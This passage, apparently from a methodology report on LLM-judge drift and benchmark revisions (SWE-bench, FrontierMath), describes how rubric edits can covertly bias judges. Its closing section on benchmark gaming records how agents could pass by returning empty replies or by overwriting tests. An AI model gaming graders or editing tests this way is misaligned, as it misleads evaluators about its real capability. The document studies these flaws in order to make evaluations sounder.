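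Reviewing a judge's verdicts during the pilot can also help. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts reviewed a chatbot's outputs alongside a judge's ratings. Mismatches led the team to clarify the wording, adjust the scales and add guidance. The experts may adopt the judge's view, so they should probably grade the outputs themselves first.

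The freeze date lets readers see whether the team changed the rubric after seeing the results it reports. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use judges, includes questions about whether researchers changed the criteria after tuning the judge and what their stopping criterion was. Changes made after the freeze belong in the benchmark's published revision history. Freezing the rubric doesn't prevent judge drift, which the tests in *Who Drifted* (2026) created by swapping the underlying model.

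Regrading will turn up some differences even if nobody's criteria changed, because people are inconsistent. The direction of the changes helps distinguish this inconsistency from drift. Suppose a grader regrades 50 early items and changes eight grades. Four changes in each direction would look like noise. If all eight went from bad to good, drift would be much more likely, since random changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way only about 0.8% of the time. Hiding the old grades is important because a grader who can see them may repeat them to stay consistent.

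A final check of the criteria on fresh outputs is the best protection against overfitting. In a user study of a tool for refining criteria, *Evalet* (2025) tested each participant's revised criteria on 100 newly generated outputs per task. The judge ran three times on each output because its verdicts varied even at temperature 0. If a team rewrites its rubric to fix a problem found in the fresh outputs, it needs another new set, because the old one is no longer an independent test, as with the reused holdout in Dwork and colleagues' simulation.

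## Experiments with changed judges and rewritten rubrics

When an average score falls from one month to the next, the tested system may have become worse. But the judge may also have become stricter, or someone may have edited the rubric. Rescoring an anchor set separates the first cause from the other two:

| What changed | Scores on new answers | Scores on the anchor set |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system got worse | Fall | Stay the same |
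| A new judge model is stricter | Fall | Fall |
| A new rubric is stricter | Fall | Fall |

The answers in the anchor set never change, so a worse system can't lower their scores. To separate the effect of a new judge from that of a new rubric, the team can run the old judge with the new rubric, if the old judge is still available.

### What a new version does to the scores

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer version from the same company:

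| Change of judge | Average shift in marks | Correlation with human marks, old and new |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

Newer versions weren't consistently stricter, and two successive updates of Claude Sonnet moved the marks in opposite directions. Correlation with human marks hardly changed, because shifting every mark by the same amount doesn't affect correlation. A team that checked only correlation would have approved Sonnet 4.6 and then seen marks drop by 133 points. All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts.

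A judge's scoring can also change while its average score stays about the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma's average shift was small enough to be due to chance, but the newer version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. The newer Gemma may well be a better judge, since it also separated sound from flawed anchor proposals much more clearly.

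The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem didn't appear in a test on code reviews. It therefore seems to come from a particular combination of model, prompt and task.

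Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores have moved together, a team can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the new version of the judge no longer distinguishes good from bad, the team shouldn't use it at all.

### A monitor that tells the system from the judge

A company that updates a model may not announce it, so a team may not know when to rescore its anchors. *Who Drifted* describes a monitor that rescores them continuously. It was designed for companies that track the quality of a product's answers, but a benchmark that accepts submissions all year has the same problem. It works like this:

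1. A cheap judge scores every new answer.
2. A stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample of them, 30% in the main experiment. The program uses this sample to correct the cheap judge's scores, much as prediction-powered inference uses human labels. It tracks each topic and criterion separately, because a drop in one topic can vanish in the overall average.
3. After every fifth answer, the strong judge also rescores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. The program compares the gap between the judge's score and the human label with the average gap at the start.
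4. One alarm sounds if scores on new answers fall too far, and another if the gap on the anchors moves in either direction.
5. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of answers after the other one, the program blames the judge. If only the alarm for new answers sounds in that time, it blames the system.

Both alarms use an always-valid test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks at the results. An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for a single look, but that chance grows if someone repeats the test after every new score. With 14 independent looks, the chance would be about 50%.

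The always-valid test works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each rescored anchor that the judge has become, say, more lenient:

new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (gap now − average gap at the start))

The program rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1. It sets the size of each bet from earlier results only, and caps it so that the stake can't become negative. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a series of fair bets ever multiplies the stake by 100 is at most 1 in 100. The program makes ten series of bets, one for each direction on each of five criteria. It raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100 times its starting value, so the total chance of a false alarm about the judge is at most 10%.

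### How well the monitor worked

The experiments used two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change started at position 300. Each condition ran with 60 random seeds.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. *Who Drifted* calls this a silent version bump, although Flash is a different, smaller type of model. On assistant replies, the change raised the average score on four of the five criteria by 0.022 to 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the correctness score by 0.008. In the other test, the judge stayed the same but got a stricter prompt, which lowered four of the five scores by 0.043 to 0.152 and raised the verbosity score by 0.025. On summaries, the new model raised all four scores and the stricter prompt lowered them all.

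| | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change: monitor wrongly blamed the judge | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Worse system: monitor blamed the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| More lenient model: monitor blamed the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt: monitor blamed the judge, waiting up to 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: monitor blamed the judge, waiting up to 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

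An ordinary test repeated at every step raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant replies. A classical change-detection method, tuned to avoid false alarms, detected the more lenient model in only 8% of streams.

The monitor never attributed the lenient model's scores to a change in the system, but this was an easy test because its alarm for new answers responds only to falling scores, which a lenient judge doesn't cause. The strict prompt was a harder test. In half of the 120 streams with that prompt, the system had also become worse, and the monitor is designed to identify the judge as the cause in such cases. A team that gets this result therefore still has to check the system once it has a judge it trusts.

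Rescoring too few anchors can be worse than having none. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the monitor detected the lenient model in only 7% of streams. In a test with a larger, artificial drop in the judge's scores, the monitor used the same sparse anchors and wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 streams of assistant replies, because the alarm for new answers went off long before the anchor alarm.

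The main setting cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score everything. The cheap judge accounted for 0.125 of this, the 30% sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. Waiting up to 300 items raised the cost to about 0.7 on assistant replies. A cheaper setting cost 0.21 but missed most cases in which the system had become worse. None of these figures includes the human labels.

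Comparing the judge's new scores with its earlier scores on the same answers would reveal a change even without those labels. The labels are mainly useful for showing whether the new scores are closer to people's.

### Rescoring all the anchors at once

The monitor took a median of 498 items to detect the lenient model on assistant replies, and had rescored about 100 anchors by then. A team that knows when its judge will change can rescore the whole set under both versions beforehand. In Sunkavalli's data, comparing the two versions' scores on the same 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time.

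Detecting the 19-point shift for Claude Opus would have required about 100 essays. If the differences between two versions' marks have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the study, the standard error is 47/√20, or 10.5 points, with 20 essays and 4.7 points with 100. The team therefore has to decide what size of shift would matter before deciding how many anchors to label.

Anchors with human marks can also correct the new scores. A correction based on 100 essays removed, on average, the false drop of 133 points between the two versions of Claude Sonnet, and about 95% of individual corrections were within 13 points. But subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, measured against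 human marks that also contain errors.

Moving scores up or down a common scale can't correct a changed ranking. For a leaderboard, the safest response to a new judge is therefore to rescore every model's answers with it, which is possible only if the organisers kept them. The old judge can't always be kept, as when Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through Sunkavalli's study, before it could mark the English essays.

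### Rewriting the rubric

Rewriting a rubric sometimes has surprisingly little effect. In an experiment on medical conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria and kept the answers the same, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped in the set labelled Gemma and 32.2% in the set labelled LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and although people checked them by hand, faulty reversals may explain some of the unchanged verdicts. Even so, a team can't assume its judge will follow a new rule just because it is in the prompt.

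Reordering or rewording a rubric can change a judge's scores even when the criteria stay the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested such edits. Agreement with human marks stayed fairly stable for a method that first turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification, but shifted more for methods that rely directly on the rubric's text. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge may also give different results when it gets the identical prompt twice. To measure the effect of an edit, a team therefore also has to run the old wording twice, and compare the disagreement between those two runs with the disagreement between the old and new wordings.

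Agreement between judges isn't a good reason to approve a rubric edit. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

A more serious problem is that an edit can pass a test against human labels and still do harm elsewhere. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, measured how often a judge chose the same answer as people did, both on a benchmark used to approve the rubric and on a different dataset. These are the results for one pair of datasets about helpfulness and one about harmlessness:

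| Rubric | Helpfulness, approval benchmark | Helpfulness, other dataset | Harmlessness, approval benchmark | Harmlessness, other dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 72.8% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Tuned only on the benchmark | 73.8% | 60.4% | 72.2% | 85.0% |
| Edited to shift verdicts elsewhere | 73.2% | 52.4% | 70.6% | 54.7% |

The third rubric would pass a rule that agreement on the benchmark must not fall, yet it lowered the judge's agreement with people on the other datasets by 9.5 and 27.9 points. The second row, which shows ordinary tuning, is more relevant to teams that have no reason to suspect sabotage. Tuning changed agreement on the other datasets by −1.5 and +2.4 points in this case, and by −0.9 and −4.7 in the two other pairs that Ding and colleagues tested. Large drops therefore seem unlikely to happen by accident, though smaller ones can.

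The harmful edits looked reasonable, and in blind comparisons people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One edit favoured shorter answers, which led the judge to choose a minimal reply to a technical question over a more informative one. Another treated refusing to engage as the safest response, even to harmless requests. The edits also lowered agreement for two other judge models. Models trained on the resulting verdicts usually lost to models trained with the original rubric.

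A majority vote of three judges reduced the harmlessness drop only from 27.9 to 25.7 points. Adding a second approval benchmark reduced the helpfulness drop from 9.5 to 4.3 points but did not reduce the harmlessness drop.

### Approving an edit

These results suggest that a rubric edit, like a change to a program, needs testing on every kind of task the judge grades. Someone other than the editor should choose the test answers and keep them private. Like any reused holdout set, these answers need replacing after several edits.

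The team should also look at which verdicts changed, because many can reverse without changing the average. Suppose a judge gets 350 of 500 verdicts right, and an edit corrects 60 of its errors but introduces 60 new ones. Agreement is still 70%, although almost a quarter of the verdicts have changed. If most of the new errors involve long technical answers, the edit has introduced a bias that can't be seen in the total. Ding and colleagues also recommend testing across more domains and auditing individual cases.

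People can review the changed verdicts without knowing which rubric produced each one. They should also check some unchanged verdicts, since an edit meant to correct an error may have had no effect.

### What anchors miss

An anchor set can only show how a judge scores answers like those it contains. If a tenth of the anchors involve code and a new judge scores those 0.3 lower than the old judge did, the average falls by only 0.03, and the new judge could pass the check. The monitor in *Who Drifted* has this weakness because it pools the anchors from all topics.

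Even anchors from the right field can overstate or understate a shift. In Zhang and Yang's study, the shift for Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on other proposals. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on other proposals. The team had chosen many of its anchors because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. A random sample of recent answers would probably give a better estimate of the average shift, while clear cases are useful for checking that the judge still separates good answers from bad ones.

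The judge may also become less accurate without changing. If newer models write in a style that hides their mistakes from it, its false pass rate rises, but its scores on the old anchors stay the same. Detecting this requires human labels on current answers. The old labels can also go out of date, because people's criteria change. A team can add newly labelled answers at regular intervals and keep the old ones for a while to compare scores on both sets.

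Another risk is that a new judge may have seen public anchors in training. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen recognised 29% of the research proposals, and the older one recognised 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was larger on recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and better on average, so this doesn't prove that recognition changed the scores. Keeping some anchors private would be a sensible precaution.

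### Keeping a record of the judge

Anchors can show that scores have moved, but to find out why, a team needs a record of what it changed and when. The reporting checklist *LLJ Cards* has 45 questions on five cards. Researchers use it to report the judge's model family, version, size and settings, the date of access and the full prompt. They also describe how they turned the judge's output into a score, and which other models and prompts they tried. If the judge will stay in use, they explain how they plan to maintain or retire it.

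The checklist also asks researchers who use a company's closed model whether they offer an open alternative. This is good practice because anyone with a saved copy of an open model can rerun it later. The checklist draws on earlier advice about measurement, and its designers haven't tested whether using it makes evaluations more reliable.

Sunkavalli notes that several companies' model names can later point to a different model, so he had every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Storing the results of such checks with the model name, prompt and date would let others see whether two scores published months apart came from a judge that behaved the same way.

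## Records of how benchmarks were revised

A benchmark's scores can change when its organisers change the judge, fix questions, correct answer keys, replace tests or upgrade harnesses. Some organisers publish a record of these changes. The fullest records concern SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI.

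### What a revision can change

The type of change decides whether an organiser can update old scores from stored answers or has to run the models again. Most of these cases come from the changelogs in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*:

| What changed | Case | How to update old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Removal of 12 FrontierMath problems in June 2026 | Leave those items out |
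| Reference answers | MMLU-Redux, a relabelled sample of the exam benchmark MMLU from 2024 | Regrade the stored answers |
| Tests | An amended test list for one SWE-bench Verified task | Run the new tests on the stored patches |
| Harness | Ten times the token budget on FrontierMath, November 2025 | Run the models again |
| Scoring rule | Up to 2% of FrontierMath items may fail for technical reasons without spoiling a run | Recalculate from item-level results |
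| The world | Old software tasks that no longer run reliably | Repair the set-up and rerun, or drop the tasks |

MMLU-Redux estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. This error rate matters little when models score 60%, but it matters a lot when the best models score 90% and differ by a point or two.

The effect of a harness change can be hard to tell from chance. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% when its token budget, the limit on how much it could read and write on one problem, was increased tenfold. With the old budget, it had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so solving all of those would have added 3 points. The rest could easily be chance, since the standard error of one run on 290 problems is about 2.6 points. By contrast, Epoch AI's larger upgrade of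 its SWE-bench harness in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Harnesses can also have very large effects, as when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Scoring rules can matter more when scores are high. When a company's service kept failing during a FrontierMath run, Epoch AI retried at least ten times and then marked the problem wrong. This happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 of 290 problems. The model scored 10%, and would have scored about 11% without those problems. A model that solves 90% of problems would lose more than 6 points to the same 21 failures.

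A correct item can also go out of date. The stored answer to "Who is the prime minister?" becomes wrong after an election, so a model with newer knowledge is marked wrong and one with older knowledge is marked right. Putting a date in the question avoids this. Software tasks can become outdated too. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for reasons such as tests that need network access or old code that no longer works with the software it depends on.

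### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a user's report of a problem. The model edits the code, and the harness then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. The other set passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

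Some of these tests check for details that a model has no way to infer. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user complained that one of a function's options had no effect. The hidden test required the function to display a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion.

OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or higher on either measure. It also dropped tasks with other serious faults, removing 68.3% of the tasks in all. It then made a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, by keeping as many of the remaining long tasks as possible and drawing others at random.

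GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Removing impossible tasks must explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. The tasks that survived screening were 31.7% of the total, so at a pass rate of 33.2% they account for about 10.5 of the original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o was solving roughly 8% of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the screening was probably overzealous.

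OpenAI also checked whether the new set was simply easier. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a developer and found that scores had risen within each group, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. This is reasonable evidence, but the groups are broad. A vague description makes a task harder as well as less fair, so the screening may also have removed the harder tasks within each group.

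### What the February 2026 audit found

Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in the Verified set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to be seriously flawed:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed.
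- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things outside the description. One came from a repair that fixed three separate problems. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which o3 had struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, at 5% to 10%. Its page for the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

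Surprisingly many faults survived three reviewers in 2024. If each reviewer had independently spotted 70% of the unfair tests, all three would have missed under 3% of them, and only about 30 of the unfair tasks would have survived. Either the reviewers tended to miss the same faults, or the engineers of 2026 applied a stricter standard. Both are plausible, since the reviewers often didn't know the projects well and the engineers were looking at tasks already known to cause trouble.

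Another drawback of auditing only the tasks that models fail is that it mostly finds tests that are too strict. Suppose a model really solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the tests reject 10 of its correct solutions and accept 10 incorrect ones. It scores 60%, which is accurate because the errors cancel out. If the organisers fix only the strict tests, the score rises to 70%, which is less accurate even though every correction was justified.

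To find lenient tests, someone has to examine the patches that pass them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review such patches for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The review covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 tasks, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the patches. But maintainers can reject a patch that fixes the bug, for instance because it is badly written, so their rejection rate is not the rate at which the tests wrongly pass patches.

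In the second half of its audit, OpenAI looked for contamination. GPT-5 received each task's description, patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get task details out of three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A judge rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce some details exactly. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the text pattern central to the patch. The audit shows that each model had seen some tasks, but it does not report how many or how much this raised their scores.

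### The move to SWE-bench Pro and back

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a whole patch. In July 2026, after the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too:

1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
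2. AI agents investigated each of these several times, with access to the project's code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Pro may well be worse than Verified, where at least 16.4% of the whole set was broken. The higher figure of 59.4% for Verified covers only part of that set. The estimate for Pro could also be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter. If 5% of those are broken, the total rises by about 22 tasks.

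Others had also noticed problems. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of the whole set. The auditor judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or their tests required particular names for parts of the code, and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

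### What a score above the ceiling shows

If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a score of 80% does not necessarily mean that the model had seen the expected solutions. Solving only the sound tasks would give a model at most 70%, so a model that scored 80% must have passed some broken ones, but it can be possible to pass a broken task without having seen its solution.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of Pro's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An incomplete solution can pass these. Leaving them out raises the ceiling:

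| Estimate by | Broken in any way | Ceiling | Broken, without weak tests | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Five engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 24.7% | 75.3% |

The best score of 80.3% is then 3.6 to 5 points above the ceiling instead of 8 to 14. To reach that score, a model that passed every other task would need to pass 15% to 20% of those with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. It might pass some of them by guessing an obvious function name or following the project's conventions, and reviewers will have misjudged a few tasks. By the forum post's lower estimate, the ceiling is 85%, which is above the best score. But no model is likely to pass every sound task. By the engineers' figures, a model that failed a tenth of them would need to pass about half of the unfair ones to score 80.3%.

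The inference is stronger for SWE-bench Verified. A model that fails all 82 flawed tasks can score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, was below this limit, but a model from Anthropic has since scored 93.9%. It must have passed at least 51 of the flawed tasks, even if it passed all 418 others. Lucky guesses seem unlikely to account for so many. But o3 did not solve these tasks consistently across its 64 runs, which means it may have solved some of them occasionally, and a stronger model could pass those regularly without having seen the answers.

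The way a model passed a particular task can be evidence of whether outside knowledge helped it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a remark that the parameter was probably added in a later version of the software. This is good evidence that outside knowledge helped the model pass, but it doesn't prove that the model had trained on the benchmark itself. The knowledge could have come from the software's public release notes, which an experienced developer might also remember.

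### FrontierMath's growing error rate

FrontierMath began with 300 problems in three tiers and later gained a fourth tier of 50 harder ones. Mathematicians checked each problem before its release, yet estimates of the share with errors kept changing:

| When | Share with errors | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Early reviews | about 5% | Second reviews of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 2% known, 10% as a cautious guess | Errors collected as people found them |
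| May 2026 | about a third | AI-assisted review, before human checks |
| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed |

The first row comes from Epoch AI. The May figure comes from a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that described the errors as fatal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of 350. If the early reviewers were looking for the same kinds of error, they caught only about one in eight. A second expert reading is therefore weak assurance that a problem is sound when it takes specialists hours or days to solve.

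Such a high error rate also undermines conclusions drawn from the old scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% of the problems in the first three tiers were beyond the models of the time. Models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, many more attempts might have raised this to 70%, and Epoch AI allowed another 10% for errors. The revision has since changed or removed 128 of those 300 problems, or 43%. Replacing the 10% allowance with 43% gives an estimate below zero. Some faulty problems must have been solvable anyway, for instance when a model read an ambiguous question as intended. But the 20% estimate no longer holds, and the models may already have been close to the limit of what the faulty set could measure.

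*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's repost of Epoch AI's announcement, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, because they would fail correct answers at the same rate for every model. If 40% of the keys were wrong and no model matched one, models that truly solved 90% and 80% of the problems would score 54% and 48%.

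Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old fourth tier and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The old score is 17 of the 48 private problems. The revision removed seven problems, leaving 41, and corrected 12. If the model had failed all seven removed problems, removal alone would raise its score to 17/41, or 41%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before and then solved them all, it would reach 29/41, or 71%. The revision could therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only in this most favourable case. The two scores come from different reports, and the new one has a margin of about 7 points, so chance and different settings probably contributed too.

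### Linking an old version to a new one

When a new model's score on the new version is higher than an old model's score on the old version, the difference has two parts:

difference in published scores = effect of the revision + difference between the models

Running the old model on the new version separates them. Take an invented benchmark with 100 items, of which 20 have wrong keys. The organisers correct 10 of the keys and remove the other 10 items, which leaves 90:

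| | Old version (100 items) | New version (90 items) | Unchanged items (80) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 60.0% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| New model | 58.0% | 71.1% | 72.5% |

Suppose one company published a score of 60% for the old model in spring, and another publishes 71.1% for the new model in autumn, using the revised benchmark. The revision raises the old model's score by 13.3 points, to 73.3%, so the new model is 2.2 points worse on the same version even though its published score is 11.1 points higher.

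The last column provides a second link between the versions. If the organisers kept the results for each item, they can compare models on the unchanged items without running anything again, even when the old model is no longer available. However, the unchanged items are also the oldest, so newer models have had more chances to see them in training, and there may be too few to detect a small difference. Reporting scores on both versions for at least a few models lets readers judge how much the revision affected the results.

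In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two fourth-tier FrontierMath problems, showing that old and new scores can be linked well with little work. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and gave credit to five models or settings. The other problem was misstated, so the stored answers could not be reused. Epoch AI reran only that problem, for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two got it right. Because the tier has 48 problems, each newly credited answer raised a model's score by about 2 percentage points. Weaker models kept their old result and were not rerun, which slightly favours the stronger ones.

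For larger changes, Epoch AI reran only a selection of models. After it upgraded its SWE-bench harness, it also changed the default graph to show only results from the new version, so that nobody would mistake the jump in scores for progress in the models.

Outside organisations also need a way to compare results across harnesses. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked its set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A match on one model is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the two set-ups treat other models alike.

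Small unannounced differences can also make a comparison invalid. Companies have reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477, 489 and 500 tasks, because some tasks would not run on their systems. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how the model would do on the missing 23. The actual effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks, calculated that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

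Somebody has to maintain a benchmark after publication for it to be revised and the changes recorded. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied a checklist to 56 medical benchmarks that includes maintenance and versioning in its last phase. It found that 31 of the 56 had no clear audit or expert review of their data.

### Correcting an error or changing the standard

A revision corrects an error when the old grading was wrong by the benchmark's own stated aim. For example, one public FrontierMath problem was worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed. Their answers could be checked mathematically, so Epoch AI could accept that the item was faulty and correct the wording without anyone changing their standards for a good answer.

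Other revisions change what the benchmark measures. A larger token budget lets models work longer on each problem, and both the old and new limits were legitimate choices. If SWE-bench replaced its tests with the maintainers' judgment, it would measure whether a patch is good enough to merge, rather than only whether certain behaviour works. That might well be a better benchmark, but scores from before and after the change would not measure the same ability.

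Many repairs fall between the two. In one SWE-bench task, the description covers one problem while the tests cover three. The organisers could drop the extra tests or add the other two problems to the description. Either repair would make the task fair, but the second would make it considerably harder. In February OpenAI called such cases "wide tests", but in July it renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which shifts the fault from the tests to the description.

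Reviewers also have to judge how much ambiguity is acceptable. In 2024, any one of three reviewers could remove a task for being too vague. The agents in the July audit first looked for an answer in nearby code, as a working developer would, and found fewer broken tasks than the human reviewers did. Part of the gap between 27.4% and 34.1% may therefore reflect different standards rather than different numbers of mistakes.

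Revisions made after seeing model outputs need extra care, because people's criteria tend to shift towards the outputs they see, as in the EvalGen study. Epoch AI raised its token budget because models were increasingly exceeding it. This was sensible, and Epoch AI recorded it under a new version number, but it did adapt the standard to what current models do. A revision prompted by an output can still be sound. For example, a model's surprising answer may reveal an error in the answer key, and the correction is sound if a proof supports it. A revision resembles criteria drift when the only argument for the new rule is that a good-looking answer failed under the old one.

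The July audit guarded against this by having reviewers make their own judgment from the description, the tests and the human developers' solution before they saw the pipeline's analysis or the models' attempts. Organisers could also include a random sample of passed items in every audit and hide from reviewers which items the models had passed. Reviewers would then be as likely to find errors that raise the models' scores as errors that lower them.

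## Exploitable benchmarks and recorded cases of gaming

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench looked for faults in individual tasks. A flaw in a benchmark's harness or grader can do more damage, because it may let a model pass every task without doing any of them. Finding such a flaw shows that somebody could game the benchmark, but only evidence about the behaviour of models or their developers can show that they do. Most research on these flaws and on gaming concerns agents, whose tools give them more chances to interfere with their own grading than models that only answer questions have.

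### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench puts a model in the role of a customer service agent. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader passes the agent if the bookings are the same at the end as at the start. An agent that returns an empty reply therefore passes all of these tasks, much as null responses fool some judges. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that its 38% beats the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. Slides for a talk, Zhu's *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give 35% as the score of another model, o3-mini-high.

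Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark. It has task validity if agents with the ability being tested can complete the tasks and agents without it can't. It has outcome validity if the grader passes completed tasks and fails all others. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks and adds a part on honest reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. These are some of the effects they measured:

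| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Unchanged bookings count as success | An empty agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
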